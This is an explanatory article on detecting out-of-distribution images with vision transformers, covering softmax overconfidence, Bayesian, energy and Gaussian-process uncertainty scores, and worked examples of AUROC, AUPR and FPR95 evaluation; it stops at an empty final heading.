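# Out-of-distribution detection with uncertainty estimates in vision transformers

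## Vision transformers, unfamiliar images and measures of uncertainty

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same source as the model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID), and those that don't are out-of-distribution. The task is needed because an ordinary image classifier assigns one of its known classes to every picture, even one that shows none of them. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but without an added test it will label it as a type of food. In a self-driving car, the same test would decide when to hand control to a person.

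The classifiers considered here are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process the patches as a sequence. Transformers are now used in medicine, robotics and nuclear science, and *In Transformer We Trust* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) lists calibrated uncertainty among the properties that users in these fields need from them. Two families of methods estimate uncertainty. Bayesian methods average the predictions of many plausible models, and Gaussian processes attach a variance to each prediction. A detector reduces the estimate to one number per image, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. Throughout, a higher score means that the image is more likely OOD.

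### How a vision transformer classifies an image

Transformers come from language processing, where they take in a sentence as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) kept that design almost unchanged and turned the image into a series of square patches. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into patches of side $P$, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. The model ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with 16-pixel patches, divides a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.

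A learned linear projection maps each patch to a vector of fixed length, also 768 in the Base model. The model puts one more learned vector, the class token, in front of the 196 patch vectors and adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197. Without the position embeddings, the model would have no record of where each patch lay in the image. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed them, accuracy on a quick ImageNet test fell from 64.2% to 61.4%.

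The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers. Each layer first mixes information between tokens by self-attention. It multiplies every token by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. Softmax, a function that turns any row of numbers into positive weights with a sum of one, converts these matches into weights, and the token's new content is the weighted sum of all the values:

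$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{SA}(z)=Av.$$

Here $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the dot products from growing with that length. For the photograph, $A$ has 197 rows and 197 columns. The row for a patch that shows a dog's ear may give a large weight to the patch with the muzzle, however far apart the two are. Each layer of the Base model runs 12 of these operations, called heads, in parallel with $D_h = 64$, then joins their outputs and projects them back to length 768. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, comes before both the attention step and the two-layer network, and a residual connection adds each step's input to its output.

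After the last layer, the classification head reads only the class token. In a fine-tuned model the head is a single linear layer. It produces one number per class, the logits $f_1,\dots,f_K$, and softmax turns the logits into class probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j}}.$$

ViTs have few built-in assumptions about image geometry, so they need a lot of data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained the Large model with 16-pixel patches only on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, it reached 76.5% accuracy on that dataset. With pre-training on JFT-300M, an in-house Google collection of 303 million images, it reached 87.1%. Researchers therefore usually pre-train a ViT on a large collection and then fine-tune it on the smaller dataset of interest. In detection work, "the training data" normally means that smaller dataset, even though pre-training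 covered many other kinds of image.

### Why an unfamiliar image still gets a confident label

The softmax formula cannot assign any probability to "none of these". It divides the exponential of each class's score by the sum of all the exponentials, so the class probabilities are always positive and add up to one. If the ten known classes are animals and vehicles and the picture shows a handwritten digit, the largest probability is still at least 0.1. The closest the output can come to "none of these" is an equal probability for every class.

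Uniform outputs are rare in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trace this to the exponential, which inflates small differences, so a gap of 3 between two logits gives odds of about 20 to 1. They fed random noise into a classifier trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and it gave its predicted class an average probability of 91%. The average was 92% for typeface characters from another dataset and 86% for real digits that the classifier got wrong.

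*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks with ReLU activations can become almost certain of one class on inputs far from the training data. These networks divide the input space into finitely many regions and compute a linear function plus a constant in each. An input moved far enough from the origin in almost any direction enters a region and stays there however much farther it moves. Within that region the logits grow at different rates, so the gaps between them widen without limit and the probability of one class tends to 1. In radial basis function (RBF) networks, by contrast, the outputs shrink with distance from the training points, so the probability of each of the $K$ classes tends to $1/K$.

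The theorem does not apply directly to a ViT that classifies photographs. Pixel values have a fixed range, as Hein and colleagues point out, so an image cannot move arbitrarily far from the training data. A ViT is also not piecewise linear, and its final layer normalisation fixes the scale of the class token, which bounds the logits. These differences remove the proof that confidence must approach 1, but confidence can still be high on unfamiliar images. One remedy is to add a softmax class for inputs that belong to none of the original classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose probability comes to dominate those of the original classes as inputs move away from the training data.

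Softmax confidence is still useful for detecting OOD inputs, because a detector needs only an informative ordering and a sensible threshold. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, familiar images tended to get even higher probabilities than unfamiliar ones, so the ordering was informative although the probabilities themselves were misleading. For the digit classifier and random noise, the AUROC, which is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID input, was 90%.

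### What counts as out-of-distribution

A dataset of labelled images is a sample from a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over images $X$ and labels $Y$. Taken literally, "out-of-distribution" covers any change in this distribution, including one caused by a new camera or a cloudy day. This definition is too broad for a useful detector, so the literature divides these changes into narrower categories.

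Covariate shift means that the images change while the relation between image and label stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) writes this as $P^{tr}(X)\neq P^{te}(X)$ with $P^{tr}(Y|X)=P^{te}(Y|X)$, where "tr" marks training and "te" testing. In most detection work, semantic shift means that new classes appear. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes and illustrates each with a driving example. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system whose classes did not include bicycles, while night-time is a covariate shift because only the objects' appearance changes.

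Most OOD detection research is about new classes. Yang and colleagues require that OOD test images share no labels with the training data, and that the detector not reduce the classifier's accuracy on ID images. Under the usual definition, flagging a blurred photograph of a dog is a false alarm. The model should still label it "dog", and the ability to do so is called OOD robustness. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions in fields such as medical imaging, where operators may want a system to reject anything that departs from its training distribution, including blurred images.

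Detectors do not always distinguish new classes from known classes whose appearance has changed. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested existing methods on a mixture that included altered images of the known classes, and their performance dropped significantly. The methods had been responding largely to differences in image style, so they classified altered ID images as OOD. A simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics, which used no information about what the images depict, detected covariate shift almost perfectly. A high score on a benchmark where the new classes also differ in colour or texture is therefore weak evidence that a method recognises the new classes themselves.

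The distance between the old classes and the new ones also matters. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) defines far-OOD samples as clearly distinct from the ID data and near-OOD samples as sharing visual similarities with it. Benchmarks set the boundary by listing datasets, not by using a formula. The groupings below are from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, as reported in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026).

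| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The same paper labels the far group "covariate shift" and the near group "semantic shift", which conflicts with the definitions above because both groups consist of new classes.

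*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a detector on CLIP, a model that links images with text, using a ViT-B/16 image encoder and CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The detector separated CIFAR-10 from MNIST digits more easily than from CIFAR-100, with AUROCs of 100.00% and 91.81% respectively.

### Averaging over sampled predictions

A classifier can be unsure for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the image itself is ambiguous, as when a blurred animal could be a cat or a dog, and more training data would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data contain too little information about similar images, so that several models fit the data equally well but give different predictions for the image. More data can reduce this kind. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) notes that epistemic uncertainty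 is prominent where training examples are few, as with OOD data. A single softmax output does not separate the two kinds.

Bayesian methods separate them by keeping many models in play. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $\mathcal D$ for the training data. The posterior $p(\theta|\mathcal D)$ assigns each setting of the parameters a weight according to how well it agrees with the data and with prior assumptions. The predictive distribution is the average of the class probabilities under those weights. For a neural network nobody can compute the average exactly, so in practice one draws $S$ parameter settings and averages their outputs:

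$$\bar p(y|x)=\int p(y|x,\theta)\,p(\theta|\mathcal D)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y|x,\theta_s).$$

*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives this procedure its common name, Bayesian model averaging.

Three detection scores can be computed from the samples. Maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the largest class probability. A high value suggests an ID image, so the score must be negated to fit the convention that higher means OOD. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024), for instance, flags an image when $-\max_k p_k$ exceeds a threshold. The score can be computed from either one softmax output or the average.

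Predictive entropy, the score most common in this literature, takes account of all the classes:

$$H[\bar p]=-\sum_{k}\bar p_k\log \bar p_k.$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally probable. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and its maximum for two classes is 0.693 nats.

Mutual information isolates the disagreement between samples. It subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of their average:

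$$\underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}=\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}}-\underbrace{\frac1S\sum_{s}H[p(y|x,\theta_s)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) credits the approach to Houlsby and colleagues (2011) and Depeweg and colleagues (2018). Papers label the terms differently. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence* calls predictive entropy the aleatoric measure. In the standard decomposition, which *BaCOUn* (2020) sets out for OOD detection, predictive entropy is the total uncertainty, and only the averaged term is aleatoric.

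A two-class case with two samples makes the difference visible. All entropies are in nats.

| Two sampled predictions | Average | Predictive entropy | Average of the two entropies | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
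| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.745, 0.255) | 0.568 | 0.375 | 0.193 |

In the top row, two models confidently predict different classes. In the next row, both models give each class a probability of 0.5. The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so predictive entropy and maximum softmax probability are the same, and any threshold on them flags both images or neither. Mutual information flags only the first image, where the models' predictions differ. The bottom row is a mixed case of the kind that *JUCAL* (2026) describes, where the predictions differ in how ambiguous they make the image.

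Which behaviour is better depends on the images. Suppose every sampled model outputs (0.5, 0.5) for an image. If the image is a blurred cat from the training classes, entropy wrongly flags it as out-of-distribution and mutual information does not. If it shows a new kind of animal, entropy correctly flags it and mutual information misses it. When all the samples confidently agree on a wrong class, as they might in the third row, neither score gives much warning.

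Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, because the subtracted term is never negative. A large mutual information therefore guarantees a large predictive entropy, but not the reverse. *Looking at the posterior* (2022) accordingly treats entropy as flawed but useful in practice. Mutual information also has a weakness, because it depends on variety among the samples. If the sampling method produces near-copies of one model, the score stays near zero on every image.

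### Scores from logits and features

The scores so far use class probabilities, and softmax has by then thrown something away. It depends only on differences between logits. The logits (8, 3, 3) and (3, −2, −2) both give the leading class a probability of 0.987, although the whole vector is lower by 5 in the second case. The energy score keeps that overall level:

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)/T},$$

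where $T$ is a temperature, usually 1. For the two vectors it comes to −8.01 and −3.01. Higher energy means more likely OOD, so the image with the lower logits looks more suspect. In the two-class table, energy is undetermined, because a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) is compatible with logits (2.2, 0) and with logits (12.2, 10).

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which proposed the energy score, compares two images scored by a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The network gave a CIFAR-10 image a top probability of 1.0 and a house number from SVHN a top probability of 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the share of out-of-distribution images wrongly accepted across six datasets fell from 51.0% with softmax confidence to 33.0% with energy. Average AUROC rose only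 from 90.9% to 91.9%, and by that measure energy did worse than softmax confidence on Textures and SVHN.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is theoretically aligned with how probable an input is, so that rare inputs get high energy. This argument is loose, because the standard training loss depends only on differences between logits, and adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged. The loss alone therefore doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, and it is an empirical observation that trained networks tend to give familiar images larger ones. The level also varies for reasons unrelated to the image. According to *TriScore* (2026), some classes receive systematically larger logits on ID data even when the evidence is no stronger, so it subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the energy.

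Another option is to leave the logits aside and measure where the image lands in the network's feature space, which in a ViT can be the space of the final class-token vector $h$. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes early methods that model the features as a mixture of Gaussian clusters and score an image by its Mahalanobis distance. With one cluster per class, $\mu_c$ for the mean of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ for a shared covariance, the score is

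$$\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary little. An image far from every class mean gets a high score even if the classifier assigns it to one class with near certainty. Maximum softmax probability and entropy would both fail to flag such an image.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) combines sensitivity to distance with Bayesian averaging. It is a probability distribution over functions, specified by a mean function (usually zero) and a kernel. The kernel $K(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs and is the covariance between the function's values at those inputs. A common choice is the RBF kernel, $K(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly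 it falls.

Chen and Li (2023), in *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes*, a paper that builds attention layers out of GPs, give the standard formulas. Before any data, the function values $\mathbf f$ at any finite set of inputs $X$ follow the prior

$$\mathbf f\sim\mathcal N(0,\,K_{XX}),$$

where $K_{XX}$ is the table of kernel values between all pairs of inputs. Now suppose we observe training targets $\mathbf y$, equal to the function values plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior at a test input $x_*$ is again Gaussian, with

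$$\text{mean}=K_{*X}(K_{XX}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf y,$$

$$\text{variance}=K_{**}-K_{*X}(K_{XX}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}K_{X*}.$$

The mean is a weighted combination of the training targets, with more weight on those whose inputs are similar to the test input. The variance is its prior value $K_{**}$ minus a term that measures how informative the training inputs are about the test input.

With a single training point, an RBF kernel and $\sigma^2=0.1$, the GP variance at a test input is $1-k^2/1.1$, where $k$ is the input's similarity to the training point. The variance is 0.09 at the training point itself ($k=1$) and 0.77 at a similarity of 0.5. Far away, it returns to 1 and the mean returns to 0. GP variance is therefore a natural detection score. The kernel's decay with distance also makes the RBF networks of Hein and colleagues uncertain far from the training data.

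The targets $\mathbf y$ do not appear in the variance formula. With the kernel and noise level fixed, the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie, so it measures epistemic uncertainty and ignores ambiguity in the labels. To apply this to the two-class table, suppose the GP models the difference between the two logits and a sigmoid turns that difference into a probability. The conflicting predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) correspond to differences of +2.2 and −2.2, with a variance of about 4.8. The two coin tosses both correspond to a difference of 0, so their variance is 0. Like mutual information, GP variance is high here only for the conflicting predictions.

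A kernel that compares images pixel by pixel can give two photographs of the same dog a lower similarity than a photograph of a dog and one of a patch of lawn. A deep kernel avoids this by applying the RBF formula to the features of a neural network, $K(h(x),h(x'))$, so the variance depends on what those features capture or miss.

These formulas are hard to apply to a real image classifier for two reasons. First, class labels are not function values plus Gaussian noise, so the exact posterior has no closed form. Second, inverting $K_{XX}$ takes on the order of $N^3$ operations for $N$ training points, or about $10^{14}$ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

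Inducing points deal with the cost. They are a small set of $M$ locations $Z$ with function values $\mathbf u$ that summarise the training data. The method gives $\mathbf u$ an adjustable Gaussian distribution $q(\mathbf u)=\mathcal N(\mathbf m_u,S_u)$ and predicts from it:

$$\text{mean}=K_{*Z}K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mathbf m_u,$$

$$\text{variance}=K_{**}+K_{*Z}K_{ZZ}^{-1}(S_u-K_{ZZ})K_{ZZ}^{-1}K_{Z*}.$$

Only the $M$ by $M$ matrix $K_{ZZ}$ has to be inverted, so the number of operations falls to the order of $NM^2+M^3$. With 100 inducing points, this would be about $5\times10^8$ operations for CIFAR-10.

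Training chooses $\mathbf m_u$, $S_u$ and the kernel's settings by maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{q(\mathbf f)}[\log p(\mathbf y|\mathbf f)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\mathbf u)\,\|\,p(\mathbf u)\big).$$

The expectation rewards functions that fit the training labels. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, penalises departures from the prior. Their difference is called a lower bound because it never exceeds the log probability of the data under the model. Raising it while the kernel stays fixed brings the approximation closer to the true posterior. The bound can also be used with class labels, because random samples of $\mathbf f$ are enough to estimate the expectation when it has no exact formula.

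Under this approximation with an RBF kernel, a test image far from every inducing point gets the full prior variance, even if training images lie nearby. If the inducing points don't cover part of the training data, the detector will flag familiar images from that part as OOD.

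## What AUROC and AUPR measure

Turning detection scores into decisions requires a threshold. A low threshold catches more OOD images but also flags more ID ones, and the right balance depends on the application. Most papers report AUROC and AUPR, the areas under two curves that cover every threshold, instead of choosing one. Many also report FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%.

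Hendrycks and Gimpel set this pattern in their softmax baseline paper, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". They used a classifier's test set for the ID images and another dataset for the OOD images, then measured how well the score separated the two. Accuracy would have been a poor measure, because if 95% of the test images are ID, a detector that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. They chose AUROC instead, and added AUPR because they thought AUROC was less suitable when one class is much more common than the other.

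### The two curves, threshold by threshold

Suppose a classifier gives four ID images predictive entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 nats, and four OOD images 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1. OOD is the positive class, so the true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of OOD images that the detector flags as OOD. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID images that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD.

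Lowering the threshold past one image at a time gives the table below. Its last column shows the precision when the test set contains ten copies of every ID image.

| Flag scores of at least | OOD flagged | ID flagged | TPR (recall) | FPR | Precision | Precision, ID images × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
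| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR. It starts at the bottom left and moves up by a quarter at each OOD image and right by a quarter at each ID image. The area under it consists of four columns, each 0.25 wide, with heights of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1. Their total area is 13/16, or about 0.81.

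The same number comes from counting pairs. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to pair an OOD image with an ID image. The OOD images at 1.1 and 0.9 outscore all four ID images, the one at 0.6 outscores three, and the one at 0.3 outscores two, which makes 13 correctly ordered pairs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the general formula, in which ties count one half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(s_{\mathrm{ood}}>s_{\mathrm{id}})+\tfrac12\Pr(s_{\mathrm{ood}}=s_{\mathrm{id}}).$$

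AUROC is highest when the score is the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density at each input. That ratio changes with the OOD dataset, so no single score can be optimal for all of them, and an AUROC measures only how well a score separates a particular pair of datasets.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The usual way to compute its area is average precision, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) writes as

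$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_{j}(R_j-R_{j-1})\,P_j,$$

where $P_j$ and $R_j$ are the precision and recall after the detector has flagged everything down to the $j$-th highest distinct score. Recall rises only when the threshold passes an OOD image, so only those rows of the table contribute. Their precisions are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.67, and the average is 0.85. Some software instead joins the points with straight lines, which gives 0.84 for the same eight images.

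### Chance levels and the mix of images

If the test set contains ten copies of each ID image instead of one, the classifier and its scores stay the same. AUROC also stays at 0.81, because each rate in the ROC curve is a share within one class. Precision changes because it depends on the counts from both classes. At a threshold of 0.6 the detector still flags a quarter of the ID images, but that quarter is now ten images, so only 3 of its 13 flags are correct. Average precision falls from 0.85 to 0.60. With ID as the positive class, so that the detector's task is to pick out familiar images by their low scores, average precision rises from 0.85 to 0.98.

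If $\pi$ is the share of OOD images in the test set, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

A detector with no ability to separate the two classes flags both at equal rates, so its TPR equals its FPR and its precision is $\pi$, the share of positives in the test set, at every threshold. Chance AUPR is therefore $\pi$, whereas chance AUROC is always 0.5. In the enlarged example, chance AUPR is 0.09 with OOD positive and 0.91 with ID positive. Against these levels, the 0.60 is better than it looked, at more than six times chance, and the 0.98 is less impressive, at only 0.07 above chance.

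AUPR values in published tables cannot be compared directly across dataset pairs, because benchmark datasets differ in size and AUPR depends on the share of positives. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and SVHN has 26,032, so with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, a random score gets an AUPR of 0.72 if OOD is positive and 0.28 if ID is positive. CIFAR-100 also has 10,000 test images, so chance for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is 0.5 either way. With OOD positive, an AUPR of 0.75 would be close to chance on SVHN but halfway between chance and a perfect score on CIFAR-100. A detector with the ROC curve from the example would get 0.93 on the SVHN mix and 0.85 on an even mix.

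Hendrycks and Gimpel printed the chance level beside every AUROC and AUPR, which helps because AUPR's chance level depends on the share of positive examples in the test set. For example, a digit classifier tested against black-and-white CIFAR-10 pictures and a film-review classifier tested against reviews of other products both had an AUROC of 95%. With OOD examples as the positive class, AUPR was 95% for the digits and 60% for the reviews. The chance level for AUPR was 50% in the digit test but 11% in the review test, where the OOD set was small.

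Papers handle AUPR's dependence on the mix of ID and OOD inputs in several ways. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) evaluates on equal numbers of ID and OOD images, where chance AUPR would be 0.5. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* reports average precision separately for each share of OOD inputs. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, takes the harmonic mean of the AUPRs for the two choices of positive class. It calls the result a balanced metric, but the chance level still depends on the mix and would be 0.50 for two test sets of equal size and 0.40 for CIFAR-10 with SVHN. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on the trajectories of reinforcement-learning agents, matches its comparison samples so that chance is about 0.5 for both AUROC and AUPR, but still recommends AUROC as the main metric and AUPR as a secondary one.

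An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the score orders the images backwards, and negating the score would turn an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. It can also be a sign of a faulty test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) investigates an AUROC of 0.326 on a near-OOD split of a collection of document images. Memos, the class treated as OOD, had been in the detector's training data, so the detector scored them as more familiar than the held-out ID documents.

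### Which class counts as positive

Swapping the positive and negative classes and negating the score leaves AUROC unchanged, because every correctly ordered pair stays correctly ordered, but it changes AUPR and FPR95. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore reported two versions of AUPR, as did Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. AUPR-In treats ID images as positive, and AUPR-Out treats OOD images as positive.

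FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. If OOD images are the positive class, it is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. If ID images are the positive class, it is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the ID images. Liu and colleagues used the second definition when they reported a fall in FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% for the energy score.

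The eight-image example is symmetric, so both versions of each metric give the same value. A second detector, B, breaks the symmetry by giving the ID images scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the OOD images 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.1. With four images in each class, "95%" means all four.

| | AUROC | AUPR-Out | AUPR-In | FPR95, OOD positive | FPR95, ID positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 50% | 50% |
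| Detector B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 25% | 75% |

The detectors have the same AUROC, but on each of the other metrics, which detector scores better depends on which class is treated as positive. Detector B gives one ID image a very high score. A threshold that catches every OOD image produces only that one false alarm, but accepting every ID image requires a threshold above 0.9, which misses three of the four OOD images.

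Even on a large test set, a detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still accept almost all OOD images at a commonly used threshold. Liang and colleagues used maximum softmax probability to score a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 against images of Gaussian noise. AUROC was 84.3%, which is "good" on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel gave but called debatable. With ID as the positive class, FPR95 was 99.2%, meaning that a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-100 images also accepted almost all the noise. AUPR-In was 90.2%, but AUPR-Out was only 70.9% because many of the least confident predictions were for ID images.

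Readers often have to work out which version a paper uses. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports that both conventions are in use and that some papers don't say which they use. It also notes that FPR95 in the OpenOOD benchmark is a different quantity from FPR95 in a well-known 2022 detection paper.

Papers still differ in which class they treat as positive and how they define FPR95. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) treats ID images as positive, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) defines FPR95 as the rate at which ID samples are mistaken for OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* treats OOD as positive for AUROC but sets the FPR95 threshold where 95% of the ID data is classified as ID. *GOLD* (2025) gives both definitions in a single paragraph. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation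 Framework* (2025) uses a clearer measure, the share of OOD samples detected at a stated false alarm rate.

### Ties, rescaling and average ranks

Tied scores are common when a network is very confident. In 32-bit arithmetic, the top softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 once the leading logit is about 17 ahead of the rest, so every image beyond that margin gets the same score. On an ROC curve, a tie between an ID and an OOD image makes a diagonal step instead of a vertical and a horizontal one. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) adds up the area in trapezoids, which gives the tied pair half credit.

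When scores are tied, AUPR can depend on how it is computed. If the OOD image at 0.6 and the ID image at 0.7 had the same score, average precision over distinct scores would be 0.85. A program that sorted the images and treated tied ones as separate steps would return 0.85 or 0.92, depending on which image came first in the file. When all the scores are equal, AUROC is 0.5, and *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) takes AUPR to be the share of positives.

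All three metrics depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling every entropy or taking its square root changes none of them. This helps when comparing papers that use different scores. With two classes, maximum softmax probability and entropy always put images in the same order, so their AUROCs are equal. With more classes the orders can differ, but usually not by much. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested the KL divergence between the softmax output and the uniform distribution, which is $\log K$ minus the entropy and so ranks images exactly as entropy does. The areas under its curves were highly correlated with those for maximum softmax probability.

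Unlike an order-preserving rescaling of the scores, dividing the logits by a temperature can change how images rank, because it acts before the softmax. Suppose one image has logits (4, 3, −10) and another has logits (4, 2, 2). At a temperature of 1, their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, so the first image looks more likely to be out-of-distribution. At a temperature of 1,000, both are close to one third, but the first is slightly higher, so the order is reversed. ODIN, Liang and colleagues' detector, relies partly on this effect. It combines a high temperature with a small change to the pixels that raises the network's confidence, and it cut FPR95 on the noise images from 99.2% to 1.0%.

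Papers that compare methods on many dataset pairs sometimes rank the methods on each pair and average the ranks, as Chen and Li do for their GP attention. Average ranks avoid the problem of different chance levels, but they ignore the size of the differences. For example, if method A has AUROCs of 0.991, 0.992 and 0.60 on three pairs, and method B has 0.990, 0.991 and 0.90, A gets the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67, although it leads by only 0.001 on two pairs and trails by 0.30 on the third. Ranks also depend on which other methods are in the table. If two more methods finish behind both A and B on the first two pairs and between them on the third, A's average rank becomes 2.00 and B's stays at 1.67, so B moves ahead even though neither method's scores have changed.

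A lead of 0.001 may also be due to chance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) stresses that a test set gives only an estimate of a score's true AUROC, yet in a ranking even the smallest lead counts as a full place. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead groups methods that a statistical test cannot separate. It compares 20 scores in 48 settings, some of them with a ViT, and checks whether the winners depend on the metric. One metric is an area that covers all thresholds and measures how much risk remains as the model rejects more inputs. The winner by this area was also in the leading group by FPR95 in 83% of the settings. The leading group averaged 4.1 methods by FPR95 and 2.5 by the area, so using a single operating point mostly left more methods tied.

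### Does AUPR suit rare positives?

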